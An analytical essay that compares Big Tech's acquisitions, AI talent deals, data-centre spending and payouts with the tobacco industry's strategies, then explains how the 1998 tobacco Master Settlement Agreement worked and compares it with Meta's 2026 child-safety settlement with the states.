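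Buying a company outside the main business does not always avoid antitrust objections either. In 2022 the FTC sued to stop Meta from buying Within, which made a virtual-reality fitness app, arguing that Meta could have built a competing app itself. The FTC lost, and the deal went through. Amazon gave up its purchase of iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, in January 2024 after European regulators objected that it could make rival vacuum cleaners harder to find in its store. A cigarette company that bought a cheese maker had no such power over other cheese makers, but almost any consumer product Amazon acquired would compete with products sold in its store.

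Platforms have mostly bought companies close to what they already did, whereas Reynolds bought a shipping line. In *Mergers in the digital economy*, Gautier and Lamesch (2021) matched 175 purchases that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft made between 2015 and 2017 to the buyers' lines of business. The purchases mostly strengthened the buyers' position in their core markets and rarely took them into new ones. The buyers shut down most of the products, which suggests that they wanted the technology and staff. Gautier and Lamesch found only one purchase that might have been meant to eliminate a competitor.

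Many of the deals fell below the size at which American law requires companies to notify the government in advance, a threshold that rose from $63.4 million in 2010 to $90 million in 2019. A 2021 FTC study counted 616 unreported deals worth more than $1 million by the same five firms over that decade. Where the age of the acquired company was known, at least 39% were less than five years old. More than three quarters of the deals barred founders or key employees from competing with the buyer. The study did not judge whether any of the deals harmed competition. A firm removing future rivals would be expected to buy young companies and use non-compete clauses, but so would a firm buying skilled people and wanting to keep them.

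Since 2024 platforms have gained much of what an acquisition brings without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft paid the AI start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its technology, and hired most of its staff. Google made similar deals with the chatbot maker Character.AI, for a reported $2.7 billion, and the coding start-up Windsurf, for $2.4 billion. Amazon hired the founders of Adept and licensed its technology. These deals usually fall outside the merger notification rules, because hiring people is not an acquisition and a non-exclusive licence does not usually count as buying an asset. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems, and hired its chief executive. The notification rules cover voting shares, and the shares Meta bought carried no votes.

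One innocent explanation for these deals is speed, since the firms were competing for a small number of researchers and a full merger review can take a year. But the deals are faster partly because they avoid that review, so they are better evidence of a response to regulatory threat than anything in the cloud or headset businesses. This response serves a different purpose from the tobacco industry's, because the deals bring platforms closer to possible rivals and do not move wealth out of reach.

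The protection is also incomplete. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, but cleared it. A Florida mother whose son had died by suicide after using Character.AI's chatbots sued both the start-up and Google, and in 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the claims against Google.

### Do data centres buy local support?

Cigarette companies gained allies in places that grew no tobacco through their food businesses. Technology platforms have also spread across the United States through data centres, the warehouses of computers behind cloud services and AI, but each one employs few people once it is built.

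On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local measures to restrict their construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

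The towns that held these votes are not a representative sample of American towns, because a measure reaches the ballot where opponents have already organised. Many of the data centres belong to other developers, and none of the votes was about whether Google should keep its search engine. A governor who wants the investment may still be friendly to the owner. But neighbours of a food factory did not usually campaign against its owner. In Shotts's model of expropriation, an unpopular data centre may raise B, the political reward for acting against its owner, instead of C, the political cost.

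Amazon's warehouses are a better candidate because they employ many people. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* that the company planned to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States for the 2026 holidays, up from 250,000 a year earlier. Yet 17 states joined the FTC's lawsuit when it began in 2023, including New Jersey and Pennsylvania, where Amazon has many warehouses. The jobs may still have kept other states out of the case.

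### Turning cash into buildings

The platforms are putting far more cash into operating assets than any cigarette company did. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24 billion a year earlier, and expects to spend $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion. Meta forecasts $135 billion to $145 billion, about twice its 2025 total.

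Alphabet, Meta and Amazon now spend more than their operations bring in. Free cash flow, the cash left after paying for buildings and equipment, was minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta in the third quarter, and minus $42.4 billion at Amazon over twelve months. Alphabet has also promised much of its future cash. Rijo lists $924.4 billion of commitments to buy items such as chips, servers and electricity, $130.5 billion of leases that have not yet started, and $98.5 billion of guarantees, under which Alphabet pays if other companies fail to cover the cost of their data centres and power equipment.

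So the platforms pass this test in the sense that they have turned cash into other assets, but those assets may be no harder to take. Amazon's chief executive told investors that even $220 billion would not build enough capacity to meet demand, which suggests that a court ordering a sale of data centres would find buyers, as it would have for Kraft. Courts also have little need to seize buildings from companies that earn enough to pay large judgments. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over an old privacy scandal, and Meta's operations had brought in $32.8 billion in the previous quarter. Meta plans to appeal.

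The best evidence against a legal motive is that so many companies are building technology infrastructure. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Melissa Otto of S&P Global expected spending on it to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. OpenAI is building too, although it had no monopoly in search or social media to defend. The companies with the most to lose in court don't stand out, as they should if lawsuits were driving the construction.

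### Payments to shareholders

Cigarette companies held back cash from shareholders, but the platforms paid out more as their legal trouble grew. The US government sued Google in October 2020 and Facebook that December. Alphabet's share buybacks then rose from about $31 billion in 2020 to $50 billion in 2021, and Facebook's from about $6 billion to $45 billion. Both companies paid their first dividends in 2024, while the cases were still going on. Buybacks that large would have been a strange choice for managers who feared that holding or paying out a lot of cash would attract a court's attention.

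Amazon has never paid a dividend and last bought back shares in 2022, but this is weak evidence that it is holding on to cash because of the FTC. It has reinvested its money since it went public in 1997, long before anyone threatened to break it up.

Payouts have since fallen at Meta. The company reported buying back $26.26 billion of its shares in 2025 but none in the fourth quarter, when it defeated the FTC's lawsuit. If legal danger had been holding payouts back, Meta would have had reason to raise them then. Instead it was spending the money on data centres, and it now plans a new class of stock to help pay for them. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling new shares in June 2026, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. Cigarette makers bought food companies partly because they had more cash than they could use, whereas Meta and Alphabet are seeking more from investors.

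The fear behind some of this spending resembles tobacco companies' fear of the decline in smoking, not their fear of lawsuits. When Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after its October 2026 results, one fund manager, David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors, pointed to worries that AI was eating into Google's search business. Search revenue growth had slowed to 12%, from 19% in the first quarter, but Pichai said the number of searches was rising at its fastest rate in five years. Google is therefore not yet where Reynolds was when Americans began to give up cigarettes. Unlike Reynolds, it is also spending most of the money on a technology that could replace its own main product.

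## How did the 1998 settlement between tobacco companies and the states work, and who paid for it?

In July 1998 investors put almost no value on the American cigarette business of RJR Nabisco, although it earned about $1.4 billion a year. Bulow and Klemperer calculated this by taking the $13.9 billion value of the company's shares and debts, excluding Nabisco's own debts, and subtracting $8.2 billion for its stake in Nabisco and about $5.7 billion for its foreign cigarette business. Investors evidently expected lawsuits to take nearly everything the company would earn from American smokers, so any settlement that took less would make its shareholders richer. In November the four largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA), and smokers paid for most of it.

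### How the companies came to settle

The states were suing to recover the cost of treating smokers, and some of them changed the law to help them win. A 1994 Florida law let the state prove its costs with statistics instead of patient by patient, and let courts divide damages by market share, regardless of which brands the patients had smoked. It also barred the companies from arguing that smokers had accepted the risk. Around the same time, a paralegal, Merrell Williams, took more than 4,000 pages of internal documents from Brown & Williamson, and a professor put them online in July 1995. The documents indicated that the companies had hidden what they knew about the effects of smoking.

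Liggett was the first company to settle. It had less than 2% of the market and heavy debts, so LeBow, who controlled it, had little to lose by breaking with the industry. On 13 March 1996 Liggett settled the Castano case, a class action (one lawsuit on behalf of many people) for addicted smokers nationwide. Two days later it settled with five states. It promised the states a small share of its pre-tax profits, which Bulow and Klemperer described as non-existent at the time, but its promise to help them against the other companies was worth far more to them.

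Investors saw the danger at once, and Philip Morris lost about $4.6 billion in market value on 14 March alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Takes a Beating*. Dahiya and Yermack calculated that Liggett's rivals lost more than $7 billion over two days, while Liggett's parent gained $30 million. Within two weeks, the chief executive of RJR Nabisco said for the first time that he would be interested in resolving the dispute over cigarettes. In March 1997 Liggett settled with 22 states, and this time it agreed to hand over its internal documents and to state publicly that smoking causes lung cancer and that nicotine is addictive.

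The four big companies announced their own national deal on 20 June 1997. They would pay about $368.5 billion over 25 years, nearly all of it through a charge on each pack that would start at 35 cents and reach 62 cents after five years. They would also limit their marketing and accept Food and Drug Administration regulation, which Congress did not authorize until 2009. In return, the deal would have banned class actions and punitive damages for past conduct, and capped what individual smokers could collect each year.

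Bulow and Klemperer showed that the deal would cost the companies little. Most estimates suggested that a 10% price rise would cut cigarette sales by only about 4%. A pack cost about $2, so a charge of 62 cents would raise the price by 31% and cut sales by about 12%. The companies would lose about $1 billion of their roughly $8 billion in annual pre-tax profit, while governments would collect about $13 billion a year. FTC staff estimated that the companies might give up as little as $15 billion in after-tax profits in exchange for legal protection, and could even gain overall if the deal made it easier for them to raise prices together.

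Only Congress could restrict private lawsuits, bind companies that had not signed, and exempt the deal from antitrust law. The leaders of Congress and most of the public health movement had not taken part in the negotiations, and the resulting bill raised the payments to $516 billion and removed most of the companies' legal protection. The companies then ran television advertisements attacking the bill as a huge tax increase, which was true of both the bill and the deal they had signed. The bill died in the Senate on 17 June 1998.

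While Congress argued, the companies settled separately with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota for a total of about $40 billion. Each state collected its money through a charge on cigarettes sold nationwide, so smokers in California helped pay for Florida's settlement. Bulow, by then the FTC's chief economist, put the four charges at a total of 7 cents a pack. The MSA extended this method to the other 46 states without congressional approval. It ended the states' claims but left smokers free to sue, individually or as a class.

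States that had not wanted to sue had little choice about joining the settlement. North Carolina's legislature had voted in 1996 to forbid a lawsuit against the industry. But the companies would raise prices nationally whether or not the state signed, so by staying out it would only have given up its share of the money.

### How the payments work

The full text of the agreement is public, in copies such as the California Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement* and R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024). The companies owed $2.4 billion at the start, divided according to their stock market values, and four more payments, one each January until 2003. The main payment is due every April, with no end date. The $206 billion usually quoted is an estimate of the payments over the first 25 years.

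Each April payment starts from a base amount, which was $4.5 billion in 2000, $6.5 billion in 2002 and 2003, and $8 billion from 2004 to 2007. It has been $9 billion since 2008, including a supplementary payment that ran until 2017. An independent auditor raises the base each year by the inflation rate or 3%, whichever is higher, and the increases compound.

The auditor then compares the four companies' shipments in the previous year with the 475.7 billion cigarettes they shipped in 1997. The payment falls by 0.98% for every 1% that shipments have fallen. Each company pays its market share of the result. Philip Morris made almost half of the four companies' cigarettes in 1997, and at that share it would owe almost half of the payment.

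The payment due in April 2003 depended on sales in 2002, when Americans bought about 390 billion domestically made cigarettes, or 19.5 billion packs. The calculation below assumes that the four companies made all of them and that inflation never exceeded 3%. It leaves out smaller adjustments, including a deduction for the four states that had settled earlier.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
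| Base amount for 2003 | Set in the agreement | $6.5 billion |
| Add four years of inflation at 3% | $6.5 billion × 1.03⁴ | $7.32 billion |
| Adjust for an 18% fall in shipments | Subtract 17.6% | $6.02 billion |
| Divide by packs sold | $6.02 billion ÷ 19.5 billion | 31 cents a pack |

If the companies had sold only 350 billion cigarettes, they would have owed $5.42 billion, which is still 31 cents a pack. The payment therefore worked like a tax on each pack. A company that sold one more pack owed about 31 cents more, so it had to raise its price by that amount or accept a lower profit on the pack. A fixed fine of $6.02 billion would have given the companies no new reason to raise prices, because they would have owed the same amount however many cigarettes they sold.

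The charge per pack has risen as smoking has declined, so fewer smokers are paying more for a settlement over what the companies did before 1998. Even if inflation had never exceeded 3%, compounding would have raised the charge above 80 cents a pack by the April 2026 payment, before the deduction for the four states that settled earlier.

### Why smokers paid

Retail cigarette prices rose by 18.8% in the month after the agreement. In *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry*, Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon (2004) estimate that the settlements, including those with the four earlier states, cost 40 cents a pack in 1999. Between 1998 and 1999 the price of a pack rose by 73 cents, or by 64 cents after accounting for more generous coupons and promotions. On these figures, the companies passed 160% of the cost per pack on to their customers.

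The settlement probably didn't cause the whole increase. Philip Morris had cut the wholesale price of Marlboro by 40 cents a pack in April 1993 to win back smokers from cheap brands, and by early 1998 the wholesale price of premium brands had not returned to its 1992 level. The companies may have taken the chance to restore prices they had lowered in that price war. But even if a third of the 64 cents had nothing to do with the settlement, smokers were still paying its full cost of 40 cents a pack.

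Bulow and Klemperer argue that the settlement did what an illegal price-fixing agreement would have done. The companies had been charging much less than the price that would have maximised their combined profits, because any company that raised its price alone would lose customers to the others. The settlement raised every large company's cost per pack by the same amount on the same day, so each could raise its price knowing that the others would do the same. If the companies had agreed among themselves to pay such a charge into a common fund, they would have broken antitrust law, but because the states signed the agreement, the charge looked like damages.

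Bulow also warned that companies in other industries could copy the method. He imagined an environmental group suing the coal industry and settling for $1 a ton, with each company exempt on the first 80% of its usual sales. Each ton above that level would cost a company $1 more, so prices would rise by about $1, but the company's average cost would rise by less than 20 cents. The environmental group and the coal companies would both gain, and coal buyers would pay.

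People who wanted fewer smokers could reasonably reply that a higher price was the aim, and Bulow and Klemperer did not dispute that cigarettes should cost more. They preferred a deal that kept the marketing limits and the $2.4 billion lump sum, and had the companies promise not to oppose a 35-cent rise in each state's cigarette tax. Legislators would have had to vote for the tax openly, and lawyers could not have claimed a percentage of it. Under the actual deal, the lawyers were due $750 million a year for five years and $500 million a year after that, which Bulow and Klemperer valued at about $8 billion.

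The settlement cost poorer people a larger share of their income. *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement* (Gravelle, 1998), an analysis of the 1997 deal for Congress, had described cigarette taxes as regressive in this sense. The states had sued over the medical costs of low-income smokers, then settled for a charge that fell heavily on the same people. Shareholders bore the initial $2.4 billion, which the companies could not pass on to smokers, and lost profits on the cigarettes that people stopped buying.

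### Keeping out companies that did not sign

A cigarette maker that didn't sign the MSA could undercut the companies that did. Bulow and Klemperer estimated that the settlements would cost the big companies about 40 cents a pack, while cheap cigarettes cost only about 20 cents a pack to make. The MSA therefore included rewards for small companies that joined and penalties for those that didn't.

A small company that joined the settlement paid nothing on sales up to 125% of its 1997 level. This exemption was worth more per pack than the price of the cheapest brands. More than 45 companies eventually joined, according to *The Master Settlement Agreement*, a page by the National Association of Attorneys General.

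Liggett got the most for signing. It threatened to stay out, arguing that its earlier settlements freed it from any further obligation. Philip Morris agreed to buy three of Liggett's minor brands for $300 million, and Liggett would keep half the money even if regulators blocked the sale. Bulow and Klemperer valued the brands at no more than $84 million. Liggett also got an exemption worth over $100 million a year, and its parent's market value tripled.

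Under pressure from the MSA, the states passed escrow laws penalizing cigarette makers that did not sign it. These non-participating manufacturers must deposit about as much per pack as the signatories pay, to cover possible future claims, and can't touch the money for decades. Signatories can deduct their payments from taxable profits, but Bulow and Klemperer assumed that non-participating manufacturers could not deduct their deposits. They calculated that such a company would have to raise its price by 55 cents to cover a 35-cent deposit, which would leave it worse off than if it had signed.

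States had a strong reason to pass these laws. The signatories' payments fall if their combined market share drops more than two percentage points below its 1997 level and a firm of economists finds that the MSA was a significant cause. The cut is 3% for each point beyond the first two, with a different formula for very large losses. A state that has an escrow law and has "diligently enforced" it keeps its full payment, and the other states absorb its share of the cut.

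If the signatories lost eight points of market share in a year when they owed $6 billion, their payment would fall by 18%, or $1.08 billion. If states entitled to a fifth of the money failed to enforce their laws, they would have to absorb the whole cut, losing 90% of the $1.2 billion they were due. A state whose courts struck down its escrow law could still lose up to 65% of its payment.

A company that lost market share also had first claim on the money from the cut, at 40 cents for each pack it had lost. Reynolds was earning about 25 cents a pack and Brown & Williamson about 20, so once the signatories had lost enough of the market, both could have made more money from a smoker who switched to a brand outside the agreement than from one who kept buying theirs.

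Companies and states have argued for two decades about which states enforced their laws diligently. The California Attorney General's *NPM Adjustment Settlement Agreement* settled the disputes over 2003 to 2012 for the states that signed it. The Seattle Medium reported that Washington state recently settled its disputes for about $66 million from Philip Morris and more than $277 million from Reynolds and other companies. Together these sums equal about 9% of the $3.8 billion the state has received under the MSA.

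The escrow laws didn't fully protect the original four companies, which had sold 98.6% of American cigarettes in 1997. Sloan and colleagues found that the companies' share in 1999–2002 was significantly below its earlier trend, because smokers who cared about price moved to discount brands. Viscusi and Hersch, in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, thought the payments and marketing limits raised antitrust concerns. But the fall in the big companies' share is evidence against the simplest version of that concern, that the MSA locks out small competitors.

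Mergers did more to concentrate the market. Reynolds combined with Brown & Williamson in 2004 and bought Lorillard in 2015, which left two of the four original companies. The shrinking market is enough to explain these mergers, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the MSA.

### What investors and company accounts show

Sloan and colleagues (2004) compared the cigarette companies before and after the settlement, using share prices, company accounts and industry sales figures from 1990 to 2002. They found that $100 invested in tobacco shares at the start of 1999 was worth $162 by the end of 2002, compared with $112 for a group of similar industries, such as food, beer and hotels, and $73 for the S&P 500. The same investment in Reynolds, the best performer, was worth $277.

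These dates make the tobacco companies look better because the period includes the collapse of technology shares after 2000, when investors moved their money into dull businesses with reliable profits. Dahiya and Yermack's figures, which end in September 1999, show tobacco shares trailing the S&P 500 badly. The immediate market reaction is also hard to interpret. Tobacco shares surged when the companies reached the agreement but fell the next day to below where they had started, and investors, who had known about the negotiations for months, had probably already priced in much of the deal.

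The companies' accounts are better evidence. Inflation-adjusted sales revenue from American smokers was higher in 1999–2002 than before the agreement, even though the companies sold fewer cigarettes. Profits, which had been falling, returned to roughly their level before 1997. They were well above what the 1990–98 trend predicted, but not significantly different from the average for those years. The MSA therefore seems to have restored the companies' profits without producing a windfall, even though they had just promised to pay $206 billion.

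In *Litigation and the value of tobacco companies* (2005), the same researchers, Sloan, Trogdon and Mathews, used an event study to compare tobacco share prices with other share prices around news of lawsuits. They found that bad legal news reduced tobacco returns. They also found a fall in systematic risk, the risk from market-wide movements that investors cannot avoid by owning many different shares. Because investors demand higher returns for bearing this risk, the fall may have cut the companies' cost of raising money from shareholders by at least 2.2%.

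Sloan, Trogdon and Mathews attributed the lower risk to a cost increase shared across an industry with few competitors. This fits Bulow and Klemperer's account, since companies that can raise prices together have steadier profits. But tobacco shares may also have stopped following the market because technology shares were driving it in those years, so the study is only suggestive evidence of why the risk fell.

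### Marketing limits, industry bodies and documents

The companies also accepted limits on how they could market cigarettes. They had 150 days to take down their billboards and their advertisements on buses and trains. They could no longer use cartoon characters like Joe Camel, which Reynolds had already dropped in 1997, or pay to have cigarettes appear in films and television programmes. They had to stop selling clothing with cigarette brand names on it, and each company could sponsor only one event a year under a brand name. They also agreed to a general ban on targeting people under 18.

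Bulow and Klemperer thought that advertising limits like these would cost the companies little and might help them. Much cigarette advertising only moves smokers from one brand to another, so a company gains little if its rivals advertise just as much. In negotiating the 1997 deal, the companies offered to give up Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man after the first day of talks. The 1998 terms were weaker and still allowed the Marlboro Man.

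The companies moved their marketing money into price cuts. Their total spending on advertising and promotion rose from $7.4 billion in 1998 to $11.4 billion in 2001, after adjusting for inflation, but spending on everything except coupons and promotions fell. Smokers saw fewer advertisements in the street and more special offers in shops. These offers held down the price for some of the smokers most likely to quit if it rose.

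The MSA closed three bodies through which the companies had worked together: the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group; the Center for Indoor Air Research; and the Council for Tobacco Research, the successor to the research body they had set up in the 1950s. The companies could form new trade associations, but only with independent officers and lawyers, and state investigators could inspect the new associations' records for seven years. The companies also promised not to work together to suppress research, and not to misrepresent the health effects of smoking.

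The settlement placed narrow limits on the companies' lobbying. They agreed not to oppose certain state and local measures against youth smoking, such as restrictions on vending machines, and not to challenge most existing tobacco control laws as unconstitutional. They could still fight cigarette taxes, and they could oppose a youth-smoking bill if it included any measure not on the agreed list.

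The release of documents may have been the most lasting of these terms. Each company had to post on a public website, indexed, the documents it had produced in the states' lawsuits and several other cases, and add documents from new smoking lawsuits until June 2010. The University of California, San Francisco now keeps them in a public archive. The companies could withhold trade secrets and confidential exchanges with their lawyers. The exemption for exchanges with lawyers left a significant gap, because lawyers had been closely involved in the industry's research.

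The MSA is a contract, and a state can ask its own courts to enforce it after giving 30 days' notice. Each state also obtained a consent judgment, so a company that broke the main marketing terms could face penalties for contempt of court.

### What the states did with the money

States could spend the money on anything, although the companies had to promise not to support diverting it to purposes unrelated to tobacco or health. New York received $582.8 million in 2025 and budgeted $39.2 million of state money for tobacco prevention, about 7% as much, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Actual Annual Tobacco Settlement Payments Received by the States, 1998-2025*. New Mexico received $26.6 million and budgeted $5.7 million.

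Other uses varied from state to state. The Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces $33.7 Million Payment from Ongoing Settlement* (2026) reports that Nevada's money goes to a state health fund and university scholarships. Viscusi and Hersch found that each state's share of the settlement was closely related to its medical costs from smoking, though politics also influenced the shares. The states did not have to spend the money on those costs.

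Some states sold part of their future payments for cash. A state sets up a separate authority, which borrows from investors by issuing bonds, gives the proceeds to the state, and repays the investors from the settlement money as it arrives. In 2002 Washington sold 29.2% of its payments from July 2003 onwards, according to the state's Tobacco Settlement Authority. The investors carry the risk that people will stop smoking faster than expected.

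That risk is real in Ohio, where the authority had to draw on its reserves to meet its debt payments and was counting on the next April settlement payment, according to Octus' *Smoke Signals From Buckeye Tobacco April Payment Underscore Sectorwide Scarcity*. Virginia received nearly $110 million in 2026, down from $122.5 million and more than $116 million in earlier years. New York's payment fell by a quarter between 2022 and 2025. For a long time the minimum 3% increase offset much of the fall in sales, but in these states it no longer does.

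States still receive large sums from the settlement. Kentucky received $94.4 million in 2026, bringing its total to nearly $3 billion, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags* (2026). Arkansas received $44.4 million, bringing its total to more than $1.47 billion, according to the Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Announces Receipt of $44 Million in Tobacco Settlement Disbursement* (2026).

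### Did the states become the companies' partners?

Critics argue that the settlement gave the states a stake in the companies' survival. At a 1999 North Dakota legislative hearing, a representative asked whether the money would stop if virtually everyone quit smoking, and the attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, said it would. One clause also gives the states a share of the companies' profits. When cigarette sales fall but the companies' operating income exceeds its 1996 level, adjusted for inflation, the states get back a quarter of the excess, up to the amount they lost from falling sales.

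The escrow laws go further by making the states responsible for protecting the signatories from cheaper competitors, an arrangement that seems rare between a government and companies it has sued. A state that neglects this duty can lose most of a year's settlement payment.

In 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about light cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company warned that it might have to miss its next settlement payment to the states. More than 30 attorneys general, who had sued the company a few years earlier, then supported its request for a smaller bond. The judge reduced the bond, and the Illinois Supreme Court later threw out the judgment.

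The states' partnership with the tobacco companies did not extend to keeping people smoking. Governments had a financial interest in cigarettes long before the MSA, and state and federal cigarette taxes were already bringing in about $14 billion a year. Many states raised their cigarette taxes after 1998, even though lower sales reduced the settlement payments. Smokers cut back only a little when prices rise, so a higher tax reduces smoking and still brings in more money. States had more reason to neglect policies that would reduce smoking without raising money, such as prevention programmes, and New York's budget suggests that some did.

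Smoking fell after the settlement, largely because of the price rise that restored the companies' profits. Americans bought 452 billion domestically made cigarettes in 1998 and 408 billion in 1999, a drop of almost 10%. The net price rise of 64 cents was about 26%, and by the usual estimate of how smokers respond to price, a rise of that size would cut sales by about 10%. Sales were already declining by a percent or two a year, so the price rise may not account for all of the drop, but the marketing limits can account for little of it.

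## How closely does Meta's 2026 settlement with the states follow the tobacco model?

On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.2 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, which had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram in ways that harm children. Axios' *Meta settlement gives social media its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) called the deal social media's version of the 1990s tobacco settlement. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026) ranked it among the largest state consumer protection settlements outside tobacco. Several of its clauses closely resemble those in the tobacco Master Settlement Agreement (MSA), but its payment terms are quite different.

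### How the case reached a settlement

Nearly every attorney general in the country joined an investigation of social media companies that began in 2021, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. On 24 October 2023, a group of 33 states sued Meta in federal court in California, and others sued separately. Two days later, Fortune (2023) compared the lawsuits with the 1998 tobacco settlement.

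The states alleged that Meta had deceived the public about the risks of its platforms, built features that made young people use them compulsively, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which federal law forbids. As in the tobacco cases, much depended on what the company knew. The states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, obtained through the lawsuit, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. They alleged that Meta had recorded the damage to children's mental health internally and failed to warn parents. They also alleged that Meta had received millions of reports of underage users on Instagram, never disclosed them and made no serious effort to close the accounts, as News From The States reported. Meta disputed the allegations and maintained that its actions were reasonable and lawful.

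Meta's best legal defence weakened before the trial. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what users post, does not automatically protect them from claims about how they design their products. The Massachusetts Attorney General's office called the ruling the first of its kind. In June Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in the states' case, rejected Meta's attempt to have the case thrown out.

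Meta was also losing jury trials. New Mexico had sued on its own in December 2023, and in March 2026 a jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and enabling child exploitation. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it was the first time a state had beaten a major technology company at trial over harm to children. The next day a California jury awarded $6 million to K. G. M., a 20-year-old woman who had sued Meta and Google over social media addiction. *A Landmark Tech Ruling and What Lies Ahead* (Calvert, 2026) reports that no jury had previously penalised a social media company for this kind of injury to a minor.

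Social media companies then paid a combined $27 million to settle the first school district case, in Kentucky. In early August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to reduce the harm to young people, bringing the total to $942 million, according to the state's briefing, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*.

The federal trial began in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, as a test for the other states, and sought changes to the platforms and about $200 billion in penalties. Lawyers expected the trial to run through October, but Meta settled in the second week. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, thought Mark Zuckerberg gave in because of the evidence emerging at the trial and a bill pending in California. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two sides had been negotiating for more than two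 years, according to their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). The trial and the New Mexico verdicts may have affected the size of the settlement more than Meta's willingness to talk.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers received the settlement at 6 a.m. and approved it the same day. She worried that teenagers would find ways around the new controls, and asked what would happen to those whose parents could not or would not supervise them. But she was unwilling to prolong the litigation "for a tweak", the Daily Journal reported. By contrast, the national tobacco deal of 1997 needed approval from Congress, where it failed after a year.

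Only Florida, New Mexico and Texas stayed out of the settlement. Florida and Texas were also outside the MSA, because they had already made their own deals with the cigarette companies. Texas also settled separately with Meta, for more than $1 billion, and announced the deal on the same day as the other states, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

### What Meta will pay

The settlement guarantees ten instalments of about $1.17 billion each, or $11.7 billion in total. Smaller sums raise the guaranteed amount to about $12.2 billion. Ten more instalments of about $0.50 billion each depend on what Meta's rivals do, and would bring the total to $17.2 billion. The $18 billion in some headlines includes the Texas settlement.

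Meta's revenue was $201 billion in 2025, so the guaranteed amount equals about 22 days of revenue and the maximum about 31 days. Each guaranteed instalment is 0.6% of a year's revenue and about 2% of Meta's 2025 net income, which Brewer Attorneys' *Meta's Landmark Settlement Is Only the Beginning of Social Media Accountability* gives as roughly $60.5 billion. Because the payments are spread over ten years, the guaranteed money is worth between $9.5 billion and $10 billion today at an interest rate of 5%.

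The cigarette companies agreed to pay far more relative to their profits. The MSA's estimated $206 billion over 25 years comes to about $8.2 billion a year, roughly what the whole industry had been earning before tax from American smokers. Meta would have to pay the states more than $60 billion a year to match that.

But the cigarette companies could charge smokers for the MSA. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026), published two months before the settlement, pointed out that free platforms have no price to raise, though Meta could try to charge advertisers more. The form of the payment matters at least as much. The cigarette companies owed more for each extra pack they sold, while Meta owes the same instalment however many advertisements it sells. If Meta could profitably charge advertisers more, it would presumably be doing so already, so pass-through,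 the share of a new cost that a company recovers by charging its customers more, should be close to zero. Meta's shareholders will probably bear nearly all of the settlement's cost, which is small, whereas the cigarette companies' shareholders bore little of the MSA's huge cost.

Shareholders will also lose some advertising revenue if teenagers spend less time on the apps. That loss could last the full ten years and is not included in the $17.2 billion.

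The states that settled got much less per resident than New Mexico won in court. New Mexico's $942 million is about $450 per resident, while California expects $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, or roughly $40 to $55 per resident. The cases differed, since New Mexico's was partly about sexual exploitation. A higher court could still reduce New Mexico's judgment, whereas California has a firm promise of money and new rules that start within months. But New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the settlement was also weaker on protections, because it left out some that New Mexico had won at trial.

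Meta's share price on the day of the settlement is a poor guide to what investors thought of the terms. $17.2 billion is 1.7% of the value of a $1 trillion company, and large technology shares often move that much for no obvious reason. The settlement also removed the risk of a larger verdict. If investors had seen a one in ten chance of the four states winning their full $200 billion, the expected loss from that outcome alone was $20 billion, and settling for $17.2 billion could have raised the share price. An event study could not easily separate the cost of the deal from the benefit of avoiding a verdict.

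### The terms side by side

| Term | MSA (1998) | Meta settlement (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The companies admitted none | Meta admitted none |
| Duration | No end date for the main payments or marketing limits | Ten years for the payments and most obligations |
| Size of payments | Rises with inflation, falls with cigarette sales | Fixed instalments, plus others that depend on rivals |
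| Rivals | Payments can fall if the signatories lose market share | Payments rise if rivals accept equivalent limits and owe equal money |
| Equal terms | A state that gives an outside company a better deal must improve the original signatories' terms | The same for Meta; if Meta accepts stricter terms with one state, all the states get them within 30 days |
| New entrants | Escrow laws make them set money aside | A popular new app can undo the condition about rivals |
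| Auditor | Calculates the payments | Checks whether Meta is following the rules |
| Disclosure | The companies had to publish internal documents | Public summaries of confidential audit reports |
| Claims released | Those of the states and, as far as the states had the power, of local governments and public schools | Those of the participating states and territories |
| Claims kept | Those of individual smokers, alone or as a class | Those of individuals, school districts and other public bodies, and antitrust claims |

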